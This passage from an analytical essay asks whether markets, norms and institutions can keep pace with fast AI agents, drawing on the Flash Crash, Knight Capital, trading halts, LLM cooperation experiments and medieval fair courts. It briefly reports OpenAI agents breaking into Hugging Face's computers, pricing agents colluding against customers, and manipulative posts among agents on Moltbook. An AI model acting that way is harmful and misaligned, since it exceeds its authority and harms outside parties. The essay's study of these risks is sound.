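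They also say that the change from human to electronic trading has, on the whole, clearly made trading cheaper. But the race for speed is mostly waste, since firms spend heavily on microwave links and special hardware just to stay ahead of one another. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim showed in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that faster machines don't use up the available profit either. They studied two investments that both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Gaps between the two prices typically lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

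### Crashes shorter than a second

Most races barely move the price, but share prices sometimes spike or crash in less than 1.5 seconds. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) found 18,520 of these events between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day. According to Gizmodo, an event counted if the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%.

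The number of events rose steeply at durations too short for a person to respond. Johnson and colleagues concluded that trading had entered an "all-machine phase", in which people can no longer intervene. Their explanation is that very fast programs have time for only a few simple strategies, so many do the same thing at once.

Other researchers doubt that crowds of programs caused most of these events. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon traced most of the crashes they studied to a type of order that keeps trading on one exchange at worse and worse prices without checking for better ones elsewhere. A single impatient seller could cause such a crash. Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues found in 2018 that high-frequency firms usually traded against extreme price movements, which dampens them, but did so less reliably when several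 shares moved at once.

The definition also makes cheap shares more likely to qualify. Ten one-cent falls take 1% off a $10 share, which is enough to count, but only 0.1% off a $100 share. The study found many of its events in bank shares around the 2008 financial crisis, when those shares had become much cheaper. It is good evidence that prices can jump and recover before anyone could step in, but weaker evidence that the machines triggered each other's trades. It did not measure who lost money.

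### The Flash Crash

The best-documented case, on 6 May 2010, lasted minutes rather than milliseconds. Worries about European debt had already been pushing American share prices down, and buyers were becoming scarce.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same company, done partly by hand, had taken more than five hours.

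High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identifies this as the central problem. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. If the firms then traded contracts among themselves until volume reached 60,000, the program would sell 5,400, even though no new buyers had appeared.

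Between 2:41 and 2:44 the E-mini fell by about 3%. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but kept only about 200 of them, and the price fell by another 1.7%.

Duffy (2010), the head of the exchange operator CME, told the Senate that at 2:45:28 the E-mini's price dropped 12.75 points in half a second, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened from 0.25 to 6.5 points. CME's software then automatically stopped trading for five seconds, as it does when a fall is about to set off a chain of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price began to recover as soon as trading resumed.

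Individual shares kept falling. From 2:44, New York Stock Exchange prices for 1,665 securities reached the public 5 to 20 or more seconds late, according to ForexLive (2010). Many trading firms had set their software to stop if the data looked wrong, and the software stopped. Sell orders then reached offers to buy that market makers had posted only because the rules required them to quote some price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had been trading at around $40, sold for one cent at 2:47:54. The New York exchange had already slowed trading in Accenture, but orders went to other venues with fewer buyers, according to CME Group.

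The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, at its lowest. Exchanges had a rule for halting the whole stock market, but that late in the day the rule required a 20% fall. By 3:00 most shares had recovered. The exchanges then cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices more than 60% away from those at 2:40, but a sale at 55% below the 2:40 price still stood.

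### From five weeks to fourteen years

American regulators and exchanges responded at very different speeds.

| Response | Date | Time after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary official report | 18 May 2010 | 12 days |
| Proposal for an audit trail | 26 May 2010 | 20 days |
| First automatic halts for single shares | June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Final official report | 30 September 2010 | 5 months |
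| Price bands on trial | April 2013 | 2 years 11 months |
| Price bands permanent | April 2019 | 8 years 11 months |
| Audit trail in full operation | July 2024 | 14 years 2 months |

The first halts paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, approved them for S&P 500 shares on 10 June, five weeks after the crash. Regulating factories and leaded petrol took decades. Everyone had seen the crash happen in one afternoon, the exchanges already worked under SEC rules, and few powerful firms gained from a market in which Accenture shares could sell for a cent.

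The halts came before regulators had finished working out what had happened. The CFTC (the futures regulator) and the SEC published their final report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), in September. Chilton (2010), a member of the CFTC, said in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". An advisory committee to the two agencies (2011) added nonbinding recommendations the following February.

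American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, who had traded from his parents' house in west London. He had placed large orders that he meant to cancel, to make other traders think many people wanted to sell. Economists disagree about how much he contributed to the flash crash of May 2010. The police arrested him in April 2015, and a court sentenced him to a year of home confinement in January 2020, almost ten years after the crash. The automatic rules were already in effect during that time.

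The slowest response was the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of every order in American shares and options, from the first message to the final trade. Before it, investigators had to combine records from many sources, a process the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls cumbersome and prone to error. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion in 2024. The estimated annual cost was $55.8 million, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million.

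In July 2025, after the audit trail was complete, an appeals court struck down its funding arrangement but left the system in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The SEC has also removed customers' names and addresses to protect privacy, so investigators still rely on a 1980s system to identify customers. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to run the database itself with congressional funding, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. Accounting Today had reported in August that such a change was unlikely before late 2027.

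Halting trading when a price fell was much easier than building an audit trail of who did what. A halt needs only a price threshold and an instruction to stop trading, but dozens of exchanges and thousands of brokers had to agree on formats, clocks, privacy and who would pay for the audit trail.

### Knight Capital

A market can behave normally while one firm's software runs out of control. On the morning of 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital started using new code, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. That server still had an old program, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. The old program no longer detected when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept buying and selling.

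In 45 minutes Knight made about four million trades, almost 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 orders. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, and other investors had to rescue it within days. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old program on those too.

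The trading halts for individual stocks did little to help. They didn't operate in the first 15 minutes of the trading day, and many prices never moved far enough to trigger them. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks involved.

An SEC rule adopted after the Flash Crash already required brokers to have automatic limits that block orders above a set dollar amount. Knight's limits did not cover the account where the unwanted shares were piling up. In October 2013, 14 months after the loss, the SEC fined the firm $12 million for breaking the rule. A standing rule can therefore work at machine speed only if somebody has built it correctly into each machine, and the regulator may not find out that a firm has failed to do this until after an accident.

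### Circuit breakers and price bands

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices move by a set amount. American exchanges introduced one for the whole market after the crash of October 1987, and they tightened it after 2010. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13% below that close. If it falls 20% below, trading ends for the day.

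Futures exchanges use much shorter stops. A newer CME mechanism reacts to how fast a price moves and usually pauses trading for 2 to 10 seconds, according to Topstep Brokerage. It also pauses the related options, which would otherwise keep trading without a current futures price. CQG's *Introduction to the CME Globex Velocity Logic* explains that customers can still enter and cancel orders during the pause, so new buyers have time to arrive.

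A halt can also make matters worse, because people may rush to sell before it begins. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose an investor needs cash today and would lose c if a halt stopped her from selling. If she thinks a halt has probability q, she should accept any discount d on an immediate sale as long as

d < qc

With c at $5 a share, she would give up as much as 50 cents when q is 10% and $3 when q is 60%. As the price nears the limit, q rises and more people sell, which pushes the price closer still. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a full model of this effect, in which a halt rule makes prices more volatile near the limit and more likely to reach it.

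In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 7 January, the market fell 5% in the first quarter of an hour. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within about two minutes. The limits were so close together that investors had good reason to think they couldn't sell that day unless they sold at once. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

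The American limits are further apart. Trading stopped four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, but prices never fell to the second limit. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market, and it found no clear magnet effect. However, the exchanges and trading firms in the group were judging their own system, and nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

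Price bands work differently, by banning trades outside a range that moves with the market. For a large company's shares, the range during most of the day is

reference price × (1 ± 0.05)

where the reference price is roughly the average over the previous five minutes. If Accenture has averaged $40, no exchange may execute a trade below $38 or above $42. Trading can continue inside the band, whereas a halt stops everything. If the price stays stuck at the edge for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes on every exchange. This also closed the gap through which orders had escaped in 2010. CME Group (2010) had asked for uniform limits of this kind after the crash.

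Brogaard and Kevin Roshak found in *Prices and Price Limits* (2016) that extreme price movements became rarer and smaller after the bands came in. But on 24 August 2015, when shares fell sharply at the opening, the bands caused almost 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds, many of them funds that hold a basket of shares. Traders normally keep such a fund's price in line with the shares inside it, but they couldn't do that properly while some of those shares were not trading. Pausing individual shares can therefore disrupt the prices of funds that hold them.

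### Speed bumps and batch auctions

Trading halts and price bands limit crashes but do not affect the race to trade at stale prices. Speed bumps slow that race. IEX, an American exchange, sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. Certain offers on IEX automatically follow prices on other exchanges, and the delay gives IEX time to update those offers before a racing firm's order arrives.

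The effect of a speed bump depends on which traders it slows. In 2015 the Canadian exchange Alpha began delaying traders who wanted to accept an offer, but not market makers who wanted to cancel one. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Haoming Chen et al., 2017) found that market makers on Alpha earned more, while trading became more expensive on other Canadian exchanges. Part of the market makers' gain therefore came from investors on those other exchanges.

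Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more thorough change, called frequent batch auctions. Instead of handling messages one at a time, the exchange collects them for, say, a tenth of a second and then matches them all at a single price. In the earlier example, the nine rivals would have to outbid one another for the 1,000 shares, which would push the price from £10.00 to nearly £10.02. The market maker would probably also have time to cancel. A lead of 10 millionths of a second would matter only if the news arrived in the last 10 millionths of the interval, and the chance of that is

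10 / 100,000 = 0.01%

Firms would then have little reason to pay for a faster cable. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce what investors pay to trade by about 17%. Trading cost investors just over 0.03% of the amount traded, and the races accounted for 0.0053 percentage points of that. The estimate assumes that market makers would pass on the saving.

There is little practical evidence on batch trading. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every five seconds until March 2020, but it switched to continuous trading in the middle of the pandemic sell-off, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Some European venues run very short auctions alongside ordinary trading. More than ten years after the proposal, no large American stock exchange has replaced continuous trading with batches. Exchanges earn money by selling fast connections and data,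 and the firms that win races are among their best customers. Regulators responded within weeks to crashes, which hurt nearly everyone in the business, but they have done little about the race for speed.

### What an economy of AI agents would lack

The fifth premise of the argument from speed is that neither norms among agents nor faster human institutions will close the speed gap. Electronic trading is strong evidence that rules can work at machine speed even when the people who make them are slow. Price bands apply no matter who sends the order, so they already cover AI agents that trade shares. Use of these agents is growing quickly. At Alpaca, a brokerage that customers reach through their own software, agents' share of monthly requests rose from under 10% in late 2025 to 30% in early 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

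CME's five-second pause was in place before the Flash Crash, but most of the other rules came after the accident they might have prevented. The delay was bearable in the stock market because prices recovered within half an hour and exchanges could cancel the worst trades. Cancelling a trade was mostly bookkeeping, because in 2010 money and shares changed hands three days after a trade. But if an AI agent reveals a trade secret or breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, nobody can reverse it.

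Exchanges also control who trades, because every order comes through a broker that can lose its licence. In 2010, orders still moved to venues with looser rules until one rule covered every venue. AI agents can make deals by email, on a website or through a direct connection between two programs, so a halt on one platform might move their deals to another.

Price is a convenient signal because it is public, changes by the second, and shows a crash at once. Most contracts for leases, data or building work have no such price, and a drop in price is not a sign of fraud. Price bands also miss gradual harm, even in share trading. A price that rose by 1% every five minutes would double in less than six hours without touching a 5% band. Pricing agents that slowly learned to overcharge would not trigger the bands either, and to catch them a regulator would first have to decide what the right price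 was.

The missing record of who did what may be the hardest gap to fill. The audit trail took 14 years, even though every broker was licensed and had decades of experience in keeping records. Knight's losses gave every other trading firm a reason to check its software, but an AI agent may have no registered owner, let alone one with as much to lose as Knight.

Some markets for agents would look more like an exchange. The operator of a large online store, for example, controls who enters, sees every offer and can refund buyers. Batch auctions might suit such a store well. If it collected offers for a minute and then showed them in random order, shopping agents like those in the Microsoft simulation could no longer favour whoever answered first. The store could do this without a new law, but it would need an incentive, and stock exchanges have mostly found no reason to adopt batch auctions.

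## Whether AI agents can form adequate norms among themselves

Exchanges and regulators wrote the rules that restrain electronic trading, mostly after accidents. If AI agents could develop good norms of their own as quickly as they compete, they might not have to wait for outside institutions, and the fifth premise of the argument from speed would be false.

Norms among AI agents could be adequate only if the agents settled on a shared way of behaving that helped them cooperate and also protected people outside the exchange. Norms that help agents cooperate can still harm outsiders. The members of a price cartel, for example, all gain by keeping to an agreed price, but their customers pay more.

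### Agreeing on a convention

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models could reach agreement without anyone in charge. Groups of 24 agents met in random pairs. Each agent picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if its partner picked the same one and losing 50 if not. Agents could see only their own last five encounters and weren't told they belonged to a group.

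With three of the four models, the whole group was using the same letter by the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 needed about as many rounds as groups of 24. If each agent has one or two encounters a round, agents that each interact a thousand times an hour would agree in under two minutes.

The groups also had preferences that single agents lacked. In a version with only the letters Q and M, new agents running on Llama 3.1 chose each about half the time, but groups of them tended to settle on M. Ashery and colleagues traced this to small differences in how agents reacted to failure. An agent that had played M and then Q, without a match either time, chose M next in 85% of cases. An agent that had played Q and then M, also without a match, chose Q next in only 45%. A developer who tested new agents one at a time would have found no preference and could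 not have predicted the group's choice.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. In the similar experiment with people, about a quarter of the group had to do this before the rest followed. Among language models, the share ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. A norm that one agent can overturn would give little protection against a fraudster who can start a hundred of them.

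Agents can therefore form conventions at machine speed. But these agents' only goal was to choose the same letter, and no letter was worse for them than another, whereas most norms that restrain competition require someone to give something up.

### Cooperation across generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied a game in which one agent, the donor, can give up some of its resources, and the recipient gets twice what the donor gives. Everyone ends up richer if all donors give, but each donor does better by keeping its own resources. Agents never met the same partner twice, so giving could benefit a donor only through its reputation.

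In the simplest theory, agents help only those with a good reputation, and free riders cannot take over as long as

qb > c

where q is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation, b the benefit of a gift and c its cost. Here b is twice c, so donors must know the reputation more than half the time. An owner who can rename or replace an agent after every fraud lowers q for everybody. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) adds that the classic models often assume central monitoring of who did what, which a scattered market may not have.

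Agents that help everyone cause a subtler problem, because cheating becomes advantageous again once there are enough of them. The stable norms therefore require agents to refuse to help known cheats, and let agents who refuse keep their good reputation.

Vallinder and Hughes ran groups of 12 agents for ten generations. After each generation, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative in three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved little, and GPT-4o became slightly less generous.

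In another version, a donor could punish a recipient by spending one unit to destroy two of the recipient's. Claude agents did better with this option, though they used it in fewer than one encounter in a thousand. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer than they did without the option.

All three models are now old. Vallinder and Hughes also could not rule out that Claude tends to make a strategy more generous whenever it rewrites one, whether or not generosity improves results. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises the same doubt, and its market experiment includes a comparison group without selection.

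Newer evidence comes from a different game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four recent models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. In simulated populations of 12, strategies that earned more gradually replaced the others.

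When the three kinds of strategy started in equal numbers, aggressive strategies took over in only 2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the plainest instructions. But when aggressive strategies started with two thirds of the population and each move had a 10% chance of going wrong, they took over in 60% of the Claude runs and up to 77% of the runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chance alone would have given them 67%, so cooperation had lost most of its advantage. Such errors are common in real markets, where a late delivery can look like a broken promise.

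OpenAI's model was the least cooperative of the three that Vallinder and Hughes tested, but its successor, GPT-5.4 Mini, was the most cooperative of these four. The games differ, so the comparison is loose, but a firm that updates its model might suddenly change how its agents treat others. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), by contrast, found worse results for the group with newer models, and leaves open whether the larger population or the way strategies spread explains the difference.

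### Sanctions and self-made laws

Human groups usually keep cooperation going by punishing free riders, which takes the punisher's time or money. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents would punish at their own expense. Seven agents each received 20 tokens a round and could put some into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and shared it equally. If all seven use one pool, an agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it puts in. Yet each agent ends a round with 52 tokens if everyone gives everything and 40 if nobody gives anything.

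Before each round, the agents chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and one whose members could not. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the target. The human figures in the table come from an earlier experiment with a similar design.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
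| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (high setting) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama and GPT-4o cooperated fairly well, but they relied almost entirely on rewards, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. Cooperation without punishment may last only until someone introduces an agent built to exploit it. o1-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, free-rode most of the time.

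These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but stronger reasoning has not settled the matter since. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites later experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they would have lost nothing by doing so. People contribute less to a shared pool as the rounds go by, but Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that agents' contributions stayed flat or rose, though only in small, older models. Agents that do not react to what others do cannot enforce a norm, even if they contribute generously.

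In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents make their own laws. Five agents fished a shared lake for up to 12 rounds. After each catch, they could propose a law, written as a short computer program. A checker tested it, a majority could adopt it, and it applied from then on. Adapting took a single round, compared with years or decades in most of the human cases.

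Any fish left in the lake doubled by the next round, up to the lake's limit. A full lake held 100 fish, so it could supply 50 a round, and the five agents needed 35. All five avoided starvation in 75% of 40 runs with laws, compared with 52.5% without. The gap could be due to chance, since it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the study's six comparisons.

In the harshest version, the limit fell to 56, so the lake could supply 28 fish a round, enough for four agents but not five. Laws barely helped, with one success in 40 runs compared with none without them. The agents often drafted laws to expel a member but nearly always voted them down. In a controlled test, the same expulsion won approval 8% of the time when the ballot named the member to be expelled, and 55% when it would take effect only in some future crisis. A common reserve of 100 units raised the success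 rate to 27.5%, mostly because the agents shared it out.

Few people would want agents that readily expel one another. But the result suggests that making laws quickly does not settle who should bear a loss, a question that also delayed many human reforms. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, approved its own proposals 85% of the time when they turned out to remove another agent and 3% of the time when they turned out to remove itself, and mill owners in 1819 voted in their own interest with much the same consistency.

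### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. People can read it but can post only through an agent. It later had more than two million registered agents, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026).

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied the first nine days of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, when about 27,000 agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. It reports that the agents developed governance, economies and religion within three to five days, whereas human societies took millennia. One group founded a lobster-themed faith called Crustafarianism, with five tenets and 51 subscribers.

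But Zhang and colleagues detected these institutions by searching for keywords, so a post that mentions voting counts as evidence of governance even if nobody votes. Their own analysis of who replied to whom is evidence against such institutions, and they call the result an "illusion of sociality". Half of all posts that drew a comment had one within about 16 seconds, but 89% of comments answered the original post rather than another comment. Both agents replied to each other in only 4.1% of the pairs that interacted. Almost half of the topic communities were inactive within an hour of their creation.

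Enforcement was also weak. When a post was meant to manipulate other agents, 7.5% of the responses warned against it or reported it, while 17% discussed it as an interesting philosophical idea. These manipulative posts scored six times as high as ordinary ones on average.

Many of the agents were not independent either. Activity peaked during American and European working hours, which suggests that people were directing much of it. About 14% of agents showed signs of shared control. One operation posted the same cryptocurrency command 2,411 times under 136 names, and reputation means little on a site where one owner can use that many identities.

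Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reached a more favourable conclusion from a month of data on 148,000 agents. They found that agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them. They observed agents for longer than Zhang and colleagues did, and norms may take more than nine days to form, even among agents. But agents that run on similar models and read the same posts may come to write alike without expecting anything of one another. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) likewise asks whether posting there is social or "largely an as-if performance".

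Moltbook therefore offers some evidence that agents form conventions outside the laboratory, but little evidence that these conventions restrain them. The agents also had little to compete for except attention. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta bought the site in March 2026, so the agents' norms may matter less than the owner's rules.

### People outside the exchange

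In the experiments with letters, donations and fish, every loss falls on one of the players, who can object, retaliate or change strategy. Much of the harm in a market, however, falls on people who take no part in setting the terms.

Suppose a pricing norm earns two sellers' agents an extra $100 a day each and costs their customers $300. Other sellers will copy it for the $100. The customers' loss limits the norm's spread only if they can buy elsewhere, complain or sue. So selection can favour norms that help the agents who follow them, as Vallinder and Hughes hoped, without favouring norms that protect anyone else.

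Pricing agents that keep prices high by avoiding price wars already fit this description, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face cooperated effectively with one another. Vallinder and Hughes end with a warning about this. They ask, without answering, how to build agents that develop cooperation when it benefits society but refuse to collude against people's laws and interests. Faster norm formation may make the problem worse, because a harmful convention could be in place before any customer noticed it.

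### Normative competence

The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield asks how agents could take part in human systems of rules. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University describes her idea of normative competence, the ability to notice sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and act differently in future.

The idea rests on a model that Hadfield and Barry Weingast published in 2012. The model is about why people punish wrongdoing, while most theories of norms are about why people comply. Much enforcement comes from people with no official role, who criticise a wrongdoer or refuse to do business with him. This works only if they punish the same things, so they need a shared source of judgement about what counts as wrong. In small bands, discussion around the fire could provide that judgement. Larger societies use courts and legislatures,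 which can also change the rules without losing everyone's support.

People help enforce the law informally by avoiding firms that break it. This enforcement weakens if agents replace people as buyers and don't do the same. Suppose a firm that ignores court orders would lose 40% of its sales because people avoid it. If agents do half of the buying and consider only price, the firm would lose only 20%. The essay therefore argues that agents should sometimes refuse a good deal, for example when the supplier flouts the law.

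A competent agent is not necessarily trustworthy. The essay distinguishes competence from compliance, which means following the rules even when breaking them would go unpunished. An agent that is competent but not compliant might learn which customers never check their bills and overcharge them.

Speed also makes it harder for agents to learn norms from penalties. The essay notes that an agent can become only so competent if it has to break a rule and be penalized to learn it. An agent that acts a thousand times an hour will have acted 504,000 times if the first complaint arrives after three weeks, so it would do better to ask beforehand. The essay proposes new bodies, such as citizens' assemblies or digital juries, that would write standards and answer agents' questions as they arise. No jury could hear every question, so software might have to predict its verdicts, with real cases used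 to keep the predictions accurate.

The essay is a research agenda, and the experiments so far suggest that agents are still far from forming adequate norms. In the common-pool game, GPT-4o relied almost entirely on rewards, and in the donor game, Gemini 1.5 Flash punished so often that its groups ended up poorer. Agents that sanction people would also have to do so fairly. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) found that most model families were moving towards norms that better support cooperation. But nearly all the models also judged donors partly by the gender and cultural background they inferred from names.

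### Whether institutions would still need people

Hadfield's approach depends on institutions that answer to people. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could weaken this accountability even if no AI system seizes power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, buying and protesting, and partly because they cannot run without human participation. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so these groups can bargain by withholding their labor or money.

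As AI systems become cheaper than people and better at their work, competition pushes firms and governments to use them, and those that keep people in charge fall behind. People then have less bargaining power because they have less to withhold. Their economic and political losses reinforce each other, because whoever controls the new wealth can use it to influence laws and public opinion. Agents would adapt their norms to the parties that still had something to offer, and fewer of those parties would be human.

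Some of the history supports this. American employers accepted workers' compensation after lawsuits and unions had made the old system expensive. Governments that live on oil revenue have less need to bargain with taxpayers, and many of them are undemocratic. But being needed protects people only if they can refuse. The rubber companies in the Congo badly needed villagers' labour and took it by force.

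The best reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people can keep control through votes and property after their labour stops mattering. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet politicians court them and rarely cut their pensions. Norway was a strong democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. People could also own the AI systems, tax them, and use their own agents to watch officials and bring claims that are now too costly to pursue.

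This reply shows that people can lose economic value without losing power, but its examples are people whom others protect. Pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and people still staff the courts and police that protect their savings. The plains nations had treaty rights to their hunting grounds, but these were worth little when the army would not enforce them. Kolt expects agents to sue over broken contracts themselves, which may give their owners a reason to keep courts running. But courts that serve agents well could still be too fast or complicated for most people to use.

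Institutions have also protected people with almost no bargaining power, such as the children in British mills. Those children had allies who could vote, petition or strike, and such allies would be scarcer if nobody's work mattered. The speed of the change therefore matters. If AI took forty years to replace most labour, as long as electric motors took to transform factories, people could write their claims into law while refusing to work still gave them bargaining power. If it took five years, they might have only one or two elections in which to do so.

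## Whether institutions can be made faster, or agents slower

People would have more time to write their claims into law if agents changed more slowly, and they would need less time if institutions worked faster. Either change would be a way to avoid the fifth premise of the argument from speed.

### Courts at medieval fairs

English fairs had their own courts, called piepowder courts, because a trader who had come for a week could not wait months for the king's judges. The name probably comes from the French *pieds poudrés*, meaning "dusty feet", which described the people who used them. Parliament declared in the *Courts of Pyepowder Act 1477* that every fair was entitled to such a court, in which merchants of the fair would decide disputes over contracts and debts.

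*The 'Law Merchant' and the Fair Court of St. Ives* (Sachs, 2002) describes a case from 1293 that took two days and probably ended with the wrong result. William of Abingdon sued William Martin over £11 that Martin owed to a London cloth merchant. Martin objected that the plaintiff had no right to act for the merchant. Two days later he came back with a letter in which the merchant supposedly confirmed that Martin had paid. The merchant lived sixty miles away, so Sachs thinks the letter was almost certainly a forgery. But the court accepted Martin's argument that nobody could challenge another person's deed, so it let him go and fined the plaintiff.

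Courts in small market towns promised similar speed, but few achieved it. In *Market Courts and Lex Mercatoria in Late Medieval England*, Davis found that among the East Anglian courts whose records survive, only Newmarket's seems to have offered judgment within a day. Most of Newmarket's cases took between six and 21 weeks, because the court met only every two or three weeks. That is still faster than the roughly 50 weeks a small claim now takes to reach trial in England and Wales. But Newmarket's court heard only about 25 cases a year, and debts above 40 shillings went by law to the royal courts.

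The fair and market courts saved time mainly through procedure. They could adjourn a case from one hour to the next, and the parties and their goods were often nearby. According to Kadens's *The Medieval Law Merchant*, the "law merchant" that English records mention from the late thirteenth century also consisted mostly of procedure, with few special rules about what buyers and sellers owed each other. These courts therefore shortened enforcement time but did little for adaptation time, and even a ruling within a day would be slow for AI agents.

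### A judge without police

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) explains how the medieval courts let merchants who rarely met twice trust each other. A good reputation keeps a trader honest only if future partners know about it, and in a large community nobody can keep track of everyone. In the paper's model, a judge solves this problem by keeping a list of traders who have not paid what he ordered them to pay.

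Before each deal, a trader pays a small fee to ask whether the other side is on a list of traders who have refused to pay what a judge ordered. If not, they trade. Anyone who is cheated can complain to the judge, who orders the cheat to pay. The judge has no police to enforce the order, but a cheat who refuses to pay goes on the list and loses future business.

In a simplified version of the model, an honest deal is worth 1 to each side, the enquiry costs Q, and δ is the value of the next deal relative to the present one. A cheat gains an extra g, a complaint costs the victim C, and the judge awards J. The system works if

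J ≥ g, J ≥ C and J ≤ (1 − Q) × δ / (1 − δ)

The award must be large enough to cancel the gain from cheating and to make complaining worthwhile. It must also be smaller than the value of all future honest deals, or the cheat will refuse to pay and leave. Suppose g is 2, C is 0.5 and Q is 0.1. If δ is 0.9, future deals are worth 8.1, so any award between 2 and 8.1 works. If δ is 0.5, they are worth only 0.9, and the cheat won't pay any award large enough to deter cheating.

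Fast trading helps here because a deal only seconds away is worth almost as much as the present one. Such a system could therefore suit AI agents well, as long as their owners cannot easily rename them after a fraud. To prevent this, new identities would have to be expensive, or newcomers would have to leave a deposit.

Historians doubt that medieval trade worked this way. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public authorities enforced contracts at the French fairs that had inspired the model. According to Sachs, the court at St Ives belonged to the abbot of Ramsey, who held the fair by royal grant. His men seized goods, collected fines and took people to jail. Kadens traces the idea of a universal law made by merchants largely to seventeenth-century English polemics, when lawyers were arguing over which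 courts should hear commercial cases.

The criticism does not undermine the model's logic, but it removes the model's best evidence, because the quick courts at St Ives had the power of an abbot and a king behind them. The 1477 Act also shows that such power needed supervision, since it records the complaint that the stewards and bailiffs who ran the fair courts were misusing them for private profit.

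### Copyright claims on YouTube

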